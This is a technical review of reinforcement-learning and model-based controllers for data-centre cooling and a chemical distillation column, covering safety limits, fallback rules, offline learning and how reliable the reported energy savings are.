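The managers of the two sites could judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance in a form that software could use. One of the resulting temperature limits was a formula with six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the manager, who might change them. It amounts to a sliding target plus a tolerance of 3 degrees, with an overall maximum. With invented numbers, the water's normal target might fall from 10 °C to 6 °C as the outdoor temperature rises from 15 °C to 25 °C. At 20 °C outdoors, the target would be 8 °C and the limit 11 °C.

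Sometimes the limits on actions contradicted one another and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. This can happen even when each limit looks sensible. Suppose the load requires two chillers, each chiller needs at least 50 litres of water a second, and one pump may deliver no more than 90. If the second pump is out of use, no setting satisfies all three limits. When limits conflicted, BCOOLER returned control to the ordinary rule-based system, and the engineers worked out with Trane which limits were necessary.

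The team found other limits that were too strict by comparing the two controllers' decisions. Several times, the rule-based controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its limits had allowed it. Trane and the researchers then relaxed those limits.

These corrections all concerned limits that were too strict, which are comparatively easy to find. Contradictory limits stop the controller, and an unnecessary limit shows up when a trusted controller breaks it without harm. A missing limit produces no such sign until the controller takes a harmful action that nobody thought to forbid. The rule-based controller may have avoided that action for years only because its fixed rules never led to it, so its good record doesn't prove that the list of limits is complete.

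Luo and colleagues used rules based on engineering knowledge and past data to set the number of running chillers, and left the remaining settings to BCOOLER. They used rules because a chiller could start or stop no more than once every two hours. Turning one off therefore required predicting that the others could carry the load for that long, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

### Models that ignored the action

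Before the trials, the only data came from the rule-based controller, which always took the same action in the same conditions. Many of its settings hardly changed in the record. A network could predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone, and the early networks often did so without using the controller's actions.

A network that ignores the control settings looks accurate when engineers test it on past data, but it predicts the same result for every combination of settings, so the controller can't use it to find the cheapest one. The safety test, which measures uncertainty by how much ten networks disagree, also fails. If all ten ignore the settings, they may still agree closely, so the level of disagreement doesn't reveal the fault, and the test either passes every combination or rejects them all.

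In response, the team built unit tests, which are small checks with a known right answer. They asked cooling experts how the plant should respond to particular changes and used past data to estimate the size of each response. For instance, two chillers use more power than one at a load of 200 tons, because both run far below capacity, but they use less than one at 800 tons. The team collected a few dozen such relationships.

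Each test takes one moment from the records, changes only one setting and compares the resulting change in the model's prediction with the expected change. For example, if two chillers were running at low load, the test reduces the number to one and measures how far the predicted energy use falls. Luo and colleagues divided each error by a scale factor so that errors in different quantities could be compared. For most relationships, this was the standard deviation of the expected trend, but for energy use they chose a constant by hand because energy use varied mostly with the weather. If the constant is 20 kW and the predicted energy use should fall by 40 kW, a model that ignores the action predicts no change and has an error of 40/20 = 2, while one that predicts a fall of 30 kW has an error of 0.5. They averaged the errors over many moments and then over all the relationships, and this score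 became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

The BCOOLER team improved the score by using only 50 of the 176 available measurements and dividing the model into parts that each received only the inputs relevant to its predictions. They accepted that this sometimes increased ordinary prediction error. Even then, the model failed to learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, although these pumps consume a lot of power. The team solved this by training only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control and discarding the rule-based controller's records, of which there were about ten times as many.

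The tests cover only relationships that engineers already know about, so a model can pass all of them and still be wrong about an unusual combination of settings. Even so, the tests are a useful example for other plants because they check the property that control depends on, and engineers can run them before the controller operates any equipment.

### Drifting sensors

The plant also changed while BCOOLER was learning about it. Mineral deposits and dirt gradually reduce a chiller's efficiency, which jumps back up after cleaning. Temperature sensors drift as well. When only one chiller was running, the sensor at its outlet and the one in the shared supply pipe should have given nearly the same reading. The readings often differed, and the difference changed abruptly when a technician recalibrated the chillers' sensors.

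BCOOLER learned to work around such errors. In one case the supply pipe's limit was 7.2 °C, and a chiller's own sensor read about 1.1 °C higher than the sensor in the pipe. BCOOLER set the chiller to 8.3 °C, and the pipe's sensor then showed 7.2 °C. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement because colder water would have wasted energy.

It carries two risks. If the sensor in the pipe is the inaccurate one, the water violates the limit even though the reading meets it. And if a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, the same setting of 8.3 °C could produce water 1.1 °C above the limit. The team retrained the model every day on all the data collected so far, so at first only a small part of the training data would reflect the recalibration. The handover to the ordinary rules would limit the damage, but operators would do better to treat recalibration as a change to the controller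 and rerun the tests.

Other faults were simpler. Some sensors had stuck at one value, some gave impossible readings, and some used different units from the limits set on their readings. Software checks caught many of these faults, but others were found only through close observation or after BCOOLER had lost control of the plant. The trials were too short for Luo and colleagues to measure how much each remedy helped.

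### A predictive controller for the server floor

Another Google team used a simpler model and a short period of deliberate exploration. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) controlled the fans and water valves of several dozen air-handling units inside a large data centre. Each unit had its own PID controller, which acted independently, so some units could do little while others ran at full capacity.

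The new controller started with a model that predicted no change, whatever the controller did. For three hours it made small random adjustments to every fan and valve, limiting the size of each one and staying within ranges that past data suggested were safe. It used the results to learn a linear model in which each measurement depends on nearby equipment and on conditions over the previous two and a half minutes. It then used this model for predictive control, making a new plan every 30 seconds.

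Lazic and colleagues tried the same method with a model trained on a week of the PID controllers' records. Despite having 56 times as much data, the resulting controller had higher costs and kept less closely to its targets. The PID controllers had held the temperature of the air leaving each unit at a fixed difference from that of the water entering it, so the model could learn that pattern without learning the effects of the fans and valves. As at the Trane sites, even a large amount of data from a steady controller was a poor guide to what other actions would do. A third model, trained on three hours of data collected by acting on its own best guesses without deliberate exploration, produced the highest costs.

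In a comparison of one day of the new controller with a week of the old ones, the new controller cut the cost of running the units by 6 percent with the same kind of temperature target, and by about 9 percent when it regulated the air in front of the servers directly. The old controllers kept closer to their temperature target and were cheaper when the water was cold and the load light. Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that a precise figure for the savings would need longer experiments.

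Safety during exploration depended on limiting the controller's actions. Each fan stayed within a range that had been safe in the past. All the fans could in principle have been near the bottom of that range at once, but this was unlikely because dozens of them moved independently. A reviewer whose comments appear in NIPS's *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018) asked whether the team had also monitored temperatures at critical points. Such monitoring matters in normal operation too, because the controller's planning had strict limits only for fans and valves. It treated temperatures and pressures only as targets, with a penalty for missing them.

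### The dispute over the 2018 system

Gamble and Gao's post about Google's data-centre cooling never uses the term "reinforcement learning", though writers often cite the system as a success for the method. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) counts the Trane trials as reinforcement learning in practice but leaves out Google's data centres, which he would include only if a public primary source established that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control.

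Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe BCOOLER's core reinforcement-learning algorithm as "similar to the one used for controlling the cooling in Google's data centers". This is good evidence about the general method, but the remark is brief, was made four years later, and doesn't specify which parts were similar.

The methods are similar in that both predict the results of possible actions and choose the best. A predictive controller forecasts the plant's state with an explicit model, while BCOOLER's networks predict energy use directly from the present state and a single action. The networks learn from the results of earlier control. Each day the controller chooses the actions it predicts will work better, and the next day's training includes their results. This cycle is a standard form of reinforcement learning, but Lazic and colleagues also describe their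 predictive controller as model-based reinforcement learning, so the label doesn't clearly distinguish the two methods.

It matters more to an operator whether the 2018 system experimented on working data centres. If it deliberately tried uncertain actions, as BCOOLER did in 5 percent of its decisions, its operation would be evidence that a learner can explore safely where outages are very costly. Gamble and Gao mention only that the system discards actions in which it has low confidence, which suggests caution but doesn't support claims about safe exploration.

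### Later use

In July 2022, *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners of the corporate* (2022), a Bloomberg story published by The Star, reported that DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting the controls in Google's data centres and that Google had begun offering a similar service to its cloud customers. The story was mainly about Phaidra, a Seattle company that former Google engineers founded to sell such controls to power plants and other industrial sites, according to Bloomberg's *Alums From Google's DeepMind Want to Bring AI Energy Controls to Industrial* (2022).

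This implies at least four years of use, if direct control continued without a long break after 2018. The report doesn't establish how many data centres used the software, how much of the time it was in control, or whether it is still running in 2026. Long use by a company with so much to lose from an outage suggests that its operators found the risk acceptable. But they could rely on the fallback rules, the narrow range and the override, and the public record doesn't show how often they needed these safeguards. Such gaps in the evidence are common in this field. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of learned cooling control and related methods, concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

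## Learning from logs and simulators: cooling in working data centres

BCOOLER experimented on the plants it controlled, but only with actions it predicted to be safe. Many operators would not allow even that, but they usually have months or years of records of the plant's state, the settings in force and what happened next. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from such records alone. The other substitute for live experiments is a simulator.

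### Why untested actions look attractive

Many offline methods train a network to estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The policy then favours the action with the highest estimate. The estimate is usually close for actions that are common in the records, but for an action that nobody tried, the network has to extrapolate, and there are no data to correct its errors.

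Suppose the fans in a server room have always run at 80 or 70 percent speed, and the slower setting saved energy without causing trouble. The value of a setting combines the energy saved with a penalty for overheating. The network may extend the trend and assign an even higher value to 50 percent, although the room would overheat at that speed.

| Fan speed | Times recorded | True value | Estimate | Estimate less distance penalty | Estimate less uncertainty penalty |
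|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 70% | 4,000 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11.6 |
| 60% | 0 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 10 |
| 50% | 0 | −30 | 16 | 12 | 6 |

Using the plain estimates, the controller chooses 50 percent, the worst of the four settings. A learner on a live plant would try it, overheat the room and lower its estimate, but an offline learner can't correct the estimate this way because it can't test the setting while it learns.

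Random errors have the same effect. If ten untested actions are each worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low, there is a 99.9 percent chance that at least one is too high. The controller will then choose an action it values at 13. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* that such errors build up during training, because the network learns each estimate from its own estimate for the next step. If choosing the highest estimate adds an error of 0.5 at every step and γ is 0.99, the total error grows to 0.5 × 0.99/0.01, or about 50.

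### Staying close to the evidence

One remedy is to keep the policy near the recorded behaviour. The fifth column of the table subtracts a penalty equal to the square of the distance from the nearest recorded setting, counted in steps of ten percentage points. The controller now chooses 60 percent, which is slightly better than anything in the records. But the result depends on the penalty's strength. At half strength, 60 percent scores 13.5 and 50 percent scores 14, so the controller chooses 50 percent and overheats the room again.

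Another remedy is to penalise uncertain predictions, as BCOOLER did. The last column subtracts twice the standard deviation of several networks' estimates, here 0.1, 0.2, 2 and 5. The controller stays at 70 percent, which is safe but misses the small gain at 60. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version called MOReL, in which every uncertain action leads to a permanent halt in the model, with a fixed penalty. Both versions need a reliable measure of uncertainty, which disagreement between networks does not always provide.

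Designers can also build physics into the model. Energy balance holds at 50 percent fan speed as well as at 80 percent, so a model constrained by it is less likely to extrapolate badly. It can still mispredict the effects of a blocked duct or a worn fan.

### A model that has to work backwards

Zhan and colleagues combined these ideas in a controller for air-cooling units, which cool air with chilled water and blow it into a server room. Every five minutes, the policy sets each unit's fan speed and water-valve opening, which makes 22 settings in a room with 11 units. Its inputs are about 80 quantities, including temperatures, humidity and the servers' power use.

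The records covered 20 months in one room and 15 in another, giving about 180,000 and 140,000 samples. Standard offline learning benchmarks often provide a million samples for much simpler tasks. The records also varied little, because PID controllers had run the units throughout and staff rarely changed the temperature setpoints.

The model works as follows:

1. A graph connects each sensor to its neighbours and to the cooling units that affect it. Engineers supply these connections, so the network doesn't have to discover the layout of the room.
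2. An encoder turns the state and action into compact lists of numbers, z_s and z_a. A decoder has to recover the original measurements from them.
3. A forward model f predicts how z_s will change in one step. A reverse model g starts from the next state and predicts the change back to the present one.
4. Training penalises any mismatch between the two, which is the square of f(z_s, z_a) + g(z_s + f(z_s, z_a), z_a).

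For example, if f predicts that one of the numbers will rise from 4.0 to 4.3, g should predict a fall of 0.3 from 4.3. If g predicts a fall of only 0.1, the mismatch is 0.2² = 0.04. Zhan and colleagues call this time-reversal symmetry, after the principle that basic physical laws work equally well with time running backwards. Heat in a server room doesn't flow back into the servers, so the requirement is best understood as a consistency check. The two models can agree and both be wrong, but they are less likely to agree where there are no data.

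The policy then maximises

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − mismatch,

where a is the recorded action and λ sets the weight of the estimated return. The policy therefore loses score both for leaving the recorded behaviour and for choosing actions on which the forward and reverse models disagree.

The method accounts for safety only in the reward. Each sensor in a cold aisle, where the servers draw in air, adds a penalty proportional to ln(1 + e^(T − 25)), with T in degrees Celsius. This expression equals 0.31 at 24 °C, 0.69 at the limit of 25 °C and 2.13 at 27 °C. Because the reward sums the penalties from all the sensors, cooling ten of them from 24 to 23 °C offsets letting an eleventh rise from 24 to 27 °C. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties may not ensure safety under special conditions, and they propose stricter methods for future work.

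### Tests on 22 servers

The data centre's operator would not allow unproven methods in its server rooms, so the researchers built a testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They trained on 61 days of records from the testbed and lowered the cold-aisle limit to 22 °C to make the task harder. Seven controllers, including a PID controller, Google's predictive method and three other offline learners, each ran for six hours at each of three server loads.

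Two of the learned controllers, CCA and CQL, saved energy but let the cold aisle exceed its temperature limit. CQL is designed to give cautious estimates for unfamiliar actions, but this didn't keep it within the limit. The new method never exceeded the limit and was the most efficient of the controllers that stayed within it. Multiplying the temperature penalty by five or ten made little difference to its energy use, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one particular penalty weight. Without the symmetry requirement, the controller saved less energy.

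### Two thousand hours in production

The main experiments ran from January to December 2024 in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China that hosted a large video-sharing website. Global Data Solutions supported the experiments, helped fund the research and employed some of the researchers. The team first checked candidate policies against records and inspected the actions the policies chose without carrying them out. The chosen policy then sent its commands directly to the cooling units.

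The operator at first let the learned policy control only four cooling units per room, then six, and finally all of them. The other units stayed under PID control and could respond if those run by the policy supplied too little cold air. Once the policy ran every unit, there were none left under PID control to do this. The PID controllers presumably remained available, but Zhan and colleagues describe no automatic rule for handing control back to them.

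The main measure was the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers'.

| Controller | Room A: period and hours | Room A: ratio | Room B: period and hours | Room B: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5–6 May, 14 | 4.32–4.42% | 5–6 May, 14 | 6.03–6.04% |
| Learned, 4 units | 7–9 May, 21.5 | 3.62–3.68% | 7–9 May, 21.5 | 5.16–5.19% |
| Learned, 6 units | 23–29 September, 143.5 | 3.63% | 23–29 September, 143.5 | 5.06% |
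| Learned, all units | 11–12 November, 24 | 3.40% | 30 October–1 November, 55 | 4.85% |

These ratios give the reported savings of 14 to 21 percent. The team chose baseline periods with similar server loads, but those periods total 14 hours in each room, and the runs with all units came almost six months later. A longer comparison in Room B is more convincing. The policy controlled four units for 14 days in June, and the PID controllers then ran the same units for 14 days in July. The policy used less energy at every level of server load. Switching between the two each day, as in the BCOOLER trials, would have done more to rule out a gradual change in the plant as the explanation.

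The percentages also cover only the units in the room, not the chillers and water pumps. The policy saved fan power partly by opening the water valves further, which could have increased the power used outside the room. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in pump speeds or water temperatures after the policy took over each room, so the saving was probably real. It was small next to the servers' consumption, since cutting Room A's ratio from 4.32 to 3.40 percent saves about 5 kilowatts when the servers use 550.

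They report no violation of any safety or operating limit in more than 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. For much of that time, the learned policy controlled only some of the units. The PID controllers also kept the cold aisles below 25 °C in the 14-day comparison, so the record shows the policy saved energy without making the room less safe.

### Meta's simulated buildings

Zhan and colleagues argue that policies trained in simulated server rooms have rarely worked in practice because accurate simulators are so hard to build. In 2024, however, Meta reported that a simulator-trained policy had been setting the airflow at one of its data-centre regions since 2021.

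Most of Meta's data centres at the time cooled their servers with outside air, adding water vapour when the air was too warm or dry. The existing building-management system continued to control temperature and humidity. The policy set only the supply airflow, which determines most of the fans' energy use and affects how much water the building evaporates.

The simulator calculates temperatures, pressures and energy use from physical equations and a description of the building. Training starts from a recorded state, simulates many airflow settings and keeps those with the best results as examples for the policy. The aim is to save energy and water while either limiting the temperature rise in the cold aisle or keeping its air pressure above the hot aisle's so that exhaust air doesn't flow back into it.

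The policy's quality depends on the simulator's accuracy. Meta (2022) tested the simulator on a storm in Texas in February 2021, when the outdoor temperature fell to −19 °C. Starting from one night's conditions, and without further temperature readings from inside the building, the simulator predicted 15 days of supply-air temperatures with an average error of 0.3 °C. On 24 random dates in 2021, the average error was 0.7 °C.

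This is good evidence that the model can predict supply-air temperature in unusual weather. But the engineers gave it the airflow settings that the ordinary controls had used, so the test is weaker evidence that it can predict temperatures at the lower settings a learned policy would choose. Supply-air temperature is also easier to predict than the temperature at the hottest rack.

Meta reports that the pilot cut the fans' energy use by an average of 20 percent and water use by 4 percent, and that temperatures stayed within specification. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of speed, so at a steady speed a 20 percent saving requires about 7 percent less airflow. Meta's charts compare the policy's setting with the one the old system would have used, and Meta appears to have calculated the savings from that comparison. Meta does not report the number of interventions or describe an automatic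 fallback.

In 2024 Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres. *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (Meta, 2026) states that the method has since reached the company's air-cooled data centres, but the only savings it reports are those from the pilot. Most of Meta's newest AI sites use liquid cooling, so the pilot's results may not apply to them.

### Correcting actions with a heat balance

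Some policies continue to learn on the live plant after offline training. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents Safari, a method for that stage. The policy first learns to imitate a conventional controller from the controller's records. It then explores, while a safety filter predicts the result of each action and changes the action only as much as needed to keep the hall at or below 32 °C.

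With imitation alone, the policy caused no violations for three days in simulation, then began to overheat the hall as it looked for better actions. A neural network trained on the safe records was also a poor basis for the filter, because it predicted unsafe states badly. It needed examples of overheating to improve, but the filter was meant to prevent overheating.

Wang and colleagues used a heat balance instead. In its simplest form,

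hall temperature = supply-air temperature + k × server power / airflow,

where k is a constant that ordinary records are enough to estimate. Suppose the supply air is at 21 °C and the servers warm it by 7 °C at 80 percent airflow and by 8 °C at 70 percent. A straight line through those points predicts a rise of 10 °C at 50 percent, and a hall at 31 °C. The heat balance predicts a rise of 11.2 °C, which puts the hall above its limit. Later versions of the filter also model how quickly the hall warms within each 15-minute control period.

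The researchers counted violations over 50 simulated days of learning. With one type of cooling plant, a learner with only a penalty for overheating had about 500, while Safari had five, a reduction of 99 percent. With another type, the reduction was 94.5 percent. A filter that models the effects of actions as linear, like that of Dalal and colleagues, still allowed hundreds of violations. Switching to a safe controller after each violation also allowed hundreds, which supports checking actions beforehand.

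These percentages compare Safari with a learner that no operator would put in charge of a live hall. Five violations in 50 days would probably be more than under the conventional controller, whose records supplied the examples of safe operation. At that rate a hall would exceed its limit about 36 times a year, though usually by less than 1 °C.

In simulation, Safari used 22.7 to 26.6 percent less total power than the conventional controller. Much of the saving seems to come from the servers' internal fans, which slowed down in the model when the policy supplied colder air. A hall whose servers respond differently would save a different amount. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to halls with uneven temperatures and reported a 14 percent saving over PID control, also in simulation.

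### Later results

Yonggang Wen, one of Wang's co-authors, has since worked with Alibaba on a digital twin, a simulator kept up to date with incoming measurements. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that uses the twin to train several policies and test their proposed actions before any reach the plant. An engineer may approve or change the result. They cite surveys in which the share of data-centre respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76 percent in 2022 to 58 percent in 2024.

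The reported saving of up to 4.09 percent comes from running the policies in a twin of a real data centre, not in the data centre itself. The twin's predictions of the cooling plant's power use differed from past measurements by 1.86 percent on average. That error is smaller than the saving, but the twin may be less accurate under the learned policy, which used less airflow and colder water than the ordinary rules. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* notes that researchers rarely connect the accuracy of a forecast with the energy saved by using it.

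Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) claims promising results from reinforcement learning that makes small airflow changes within safety limits at several of the operator's sites. There is less evidence for liquid cooling. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers have often tested learned policies only at air-cooled sites. *LC-Opt* (2025) offers a simulator checked against the cooling system of the Frontier supercomputer. Its developers plan to progress to a small physical testbed, then to shadow mode, in which the controller's choices are only logged, and then to supervised control of non-critical equipment.

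### Faults, heat waves and sudden loads

None of the three main designs has a published test in which cooling equipment failed under the learned controller. Such failures are rare in records, and they change what an action does. Suppose Safari's filter approves an action after predicting that the air will warm by 9 °C, from 21 to 30 °C, but a quarter of the airflow has been lost. The air then warms by 12 °C, and the hall reaches 33 °C. Meta's simulator could represent a failed fan, but Meta does not report testing the policy with one.

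Hot weather affects the designs differently. Zhan's cooling units depend on chilled water from elsewhere in the plant. The policy receives the water's temperature as an input, but if a heat wave warms the water beyond any temperature in the records, the policy has to extrapolate. The June experiment covers two weeks of summer in one place. Meta's sites draw in outside air, so a heat wave would be a more relevant test for them than a winter storm. Wang and colleagues simulated a year of weather in Singapore and a year in Chicago, which include hot periods but not necessarily a record-breaking summer.

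Server load received more attention. When the load on one rack in Room B fell and rose sharply, a unit under Zhan's policy adjusted its fan and valve, while a neighbouring unit under PID control hardly reacted. However, the policy smooths its commands by averaging its last five outputs, so after a sudden surge only a fifth of the required change takes effect at once, and the rest takes another 20 minutes. The final version of Safari's filter allows for the steepest rise in load in its history, with no margin for a steeper one. That history covered four days at one data centre, and the test replayed the next two days.

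Wang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a final safeguard that doesn't depend on a forecast. Sensors would check the temperature every second, and a spare cooling unit would send cold air straight to any part of the hall that came close to the limit.

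## Reinforcement learning in a chemical plant and a gas plant

A learned controller from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, took over two valves that people were still setting by hand at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to JSR, whose rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. The learned controller in Zhan and colleagues' server rooms, by contrast, replaced PID loops that already worked.

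The valves serve a distillation column, which heats a mixture and separates its components by their boiling points. This column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid level has to stay steady because fluctuations can harm the product. The column runs on waste heat and steam, and the plant saves money by using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow can suddenly change the air temperature and disturb the column.

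Staff had tried to automate the valves with the plant's ordinary control system and with advanced process control, which uses a model to adjust the setpoints of PID loops. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that neither worked well enough. Operators therefore adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa. In the same article, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials says the company deliberately left alone the loops that conventional control already handled well.

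### How the algorithm learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. It builds on a method from Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010), in *Dynamic Policy Programming*, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when a new policy differs from the previous one. The update then takes this form:

new probability of an action ∝ old probability × e^(η × estimated value),

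where η sets the size of the step. Suppose the policy is equally likely to open or close a valve, and the estimated values are 2 for opening and 1 for closing. With η = 1, the probability of opening rises to 73 percent. A method that always chose the higher estimate would raise it to 100. If the next pair of estimates is 1 and 2, the probability returns to 50 percent, so random errors in successive estimates tend to cancel. Azar and colleagues prove that the performance lost to such errors depends on their running average, while the usual bounds for standard methods depend on the largest errors.

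The "kernel" is a formula that measures how similar two situations are. The algorithm estimates the value of a new situation from recorded ones, giving more weight to those that resemble it. The computation required depends mainly on how many samples the algorithm stores. A table with ten levels for each of 32 measurements would need 10³² entries. In *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, Cui (2017) instead used kernels to teach a robot hand with 32 state variables and 625 possible actions to unscrew a bottle cap.

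Factorisation reduces the number of actions a controller must compare. If each of ten valves can move in five ways, there are almost 9.8 million combinations, but choosing a move for each valve separately means comparing only 50 options. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) combined factorisation with a faster approximation of the kernel. In a commercial simulator of a chemical plant, their controller performed about as well as an advanced model-based one, without a model of the process. The column at Yokkaichi needed factorisation less, since two valves with five moves each make only 25 combinations.

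Kernels and factorisation make it possible to learn from little data on ordinary computers, but they don't make the resulting actions safe, and each can introduce errors. With a common bell-shaped kernel, the estimated value falls towards zero in situations unlike any on record. If normal operation has a value of −10, an unfamiliar situation with an estimate near zero looks better than normal operation. Factorisation means choosing each valve's setting separately, and this can overlook a danger that arises only when two valves open together.

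The penalty for changing the policy has some bearing on safety, because it discourages sudden changes in behaviour during training. But it measures how much the probability of an action changes, regardless of how dangerous the action is. Raising the probability of a dangerous valve movement from 1 to 3 percent makes the movement three times as common, but it counts as only about an eighth as large a change as going from 50 to 73 percent.

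Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara (2021), in *Cautious Policy Programming*, state that algorithms with this kind of penalty don't guarantee an improvement at every update, and that a worse policy could be physically dangerous. They therefore mix the new policy with the old one in proportions calculated to keep the expected reward from falling. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* applies a similar safeguard to the simulated vinyl acetate plant. Both methods aim to improve reward steadily, but a policy can earn more reward while breaking a limit more often.

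### Thirty trials on three water tanks

Before the column, Yokogawa tested the kernel method on a physical training rig in which water flows through three tanks in turn (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020, *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*). The controller had to hold the last tank at 30 percent full by adjusting a valve above the first, so each adjustment took effect after a delay. Every two seconds, it could leave the valve alone or move it by one or three percentage points in either direction. It learned over 30 trials of 200 steps each, which took about four hours.

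| Controller | Time to settle | Average level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 seconds | 29.96% |
| Learned, one reading per step | Did not settle | 26.56% |
| Learned, four readings per step | 82 seconds | 31.36% |

The better of the two learned controllers settled in less than half the time the PID controller took, but it then kept the level 1.4 points too high, while the PID controller was almost exactly on target. Takami and colleagues had tuned the PID controller with a standard 1942 procedure that often produces overshoot, so more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap in speed. The other learned controller failed to settle when it received one reading per step, so whether the method worked depended on the choice of inputs.

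The reward was 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|), which gives 3 points per step at the target level, 0 for an empty tank and −4 for a full one. This is adequate for a tank of water. Each trial began with staff or software draining the last tank, but operators could not restart a working butadiene column 30 times in an afternoon.

### From simulator to direct control

The column project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Yokogawa (2022) and later accounts describe the following steps:

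1. Engineers built a simulator of the column, and FKDPP learned a policy in it.
2. They checked the policy against past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred. If they couldn't explain its behaviour, or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.
3. For six months, the policy proposed valve settings from live data. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The team checked whether the column was stable, whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied.
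4. On 17 January 2022, FKDPP began to move the valves itself. It ran for 35 consecutive days, or 840 hours, until 21 February.

For six months, operators reviewed the policy's proposals and typed in those they accepted, which showed how the column responded to the policy's settings and not only to the operators' own, as in past data. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, they would have reviewed about 17,000 proposals, five times the number of adjustments in the 35 days of direct control at the same rate. But the column never received the proposals they rejected, so the trial couldn't show whether these were dangerous or merely unfamiliar. Neither Yokogawa nor Control Global reports the rejection rate, which would help operators at another plant decide when to end such a trial.

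Staff told Yokogawa they had no worries about direct control by the AI, because the plant had safety equipment and they could always stop the AI and return to normal operation. Some operators were less sure, and during the 35 days several phoned a colleague to ask if they could switch it off. The controller was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, and it could adjust both valves at once, which a person could not. The calls became part of how staff learned to accept the system, and the interviewees say that operators are now comfortable with it and learn new techniques by watching it.

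Control Global reports that the 35 days passed without a manual takeover. The phone calls make this less impressive, because operators who felt free to act on their doubts might have taken over from the same controller several times. Asking permission also weakens the safeguard, because an operator who asks before switching a controller off will act later than one who doesn't. A plant manager can fix this by telling operators beforehand that they don't need to ask.

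Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) reports that FKDPP learns in just 30 trials, but the Yokogawa consultant interviewed in the article expects a deployment to take one to two years. Learning accounts for only a small part of that work. Most of the rest of the time goes into testing and checks, which a more efficient algorithm would not shorten much.

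### What the interlocks protect

The same consultant says the controller cannot cross its limits, but explains that the software enforces them by "punishing" the policy as it moves away from the desired result. A penalty in the reward discourages the controller from crossing a limit but does not guarantee that it won't. At Yokkaichi, separate rule-based limits also constrain the controller's actions, and the existing alarms and interlocks stay active. Yokogawa connected FKDPP to the plant's control system, which works with the emergency shutdown and fire-protection equipment. At the conference covered by Control Global, Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

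This arrangement makes safety depend much less on whether FKDPP is correct, because the interlocks protect people and equipment. But an interlock that cut off the feed to an overfull column would also stop butadiene production, so uninterrupted production still depends on the policy choosing good actions or on someone replacing it in time.

The fallback at Yokkaichi is unusual because it relies on people. When the learned controller stops, operators have to set the two valves by hand, as they used to do around 35,000 times a year. After several years of automatic control, they have had much less practice. ENEOS Materials also says the retirement of experienced staff was one of the reasons for the project, so the plant may be losing the skills needed for manual control. Regular periods of manual operation would preserve those skills but would use more steam. Staff can also go back from a new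 version of the policy to the current one, but this doesn't help in conditions that both versions handle badly.

### A year of field testing

The column shut down for scheduled maintenance after the first test, and the field test then resumed. On 30 March 2023, when the test had lasted nearly a year, the two companies announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt FKDPP. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the column remained stable and no problems occurred, although outdoor temperatures had varied by about 40 °C. The longer test is better evidence than the 35 days in winter because weather was one of the main reasons automatic control had failed before. But even a year without trouble is little evidence of how the system would handle faults that occur once in a decade.

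The accounts differ on one of the main results. The 2023 announcement says that the same control model remained usable after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. The later interview article says that a new, more stable version went into use in April 2022, after the shutdown. Perhaps the old version would also have worked, or perhaps the companies count a revised model as the same one. If the model had to be revised for the modified plant, the claim of robustness is much weaker.

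The best-known figure is a 40 percent cut in steam use and the resulting carbon dioxide emissions. According to a footnote in the announcement, this refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that were a quarter of all the steam the column used, for example, the column's total would have fallen by 10 percent. The cut is also measured against manual control. That is the right baseline for this plant, which had no working automatic alternative, but the saving would probably be smaller at a plant that already controls such valves well.

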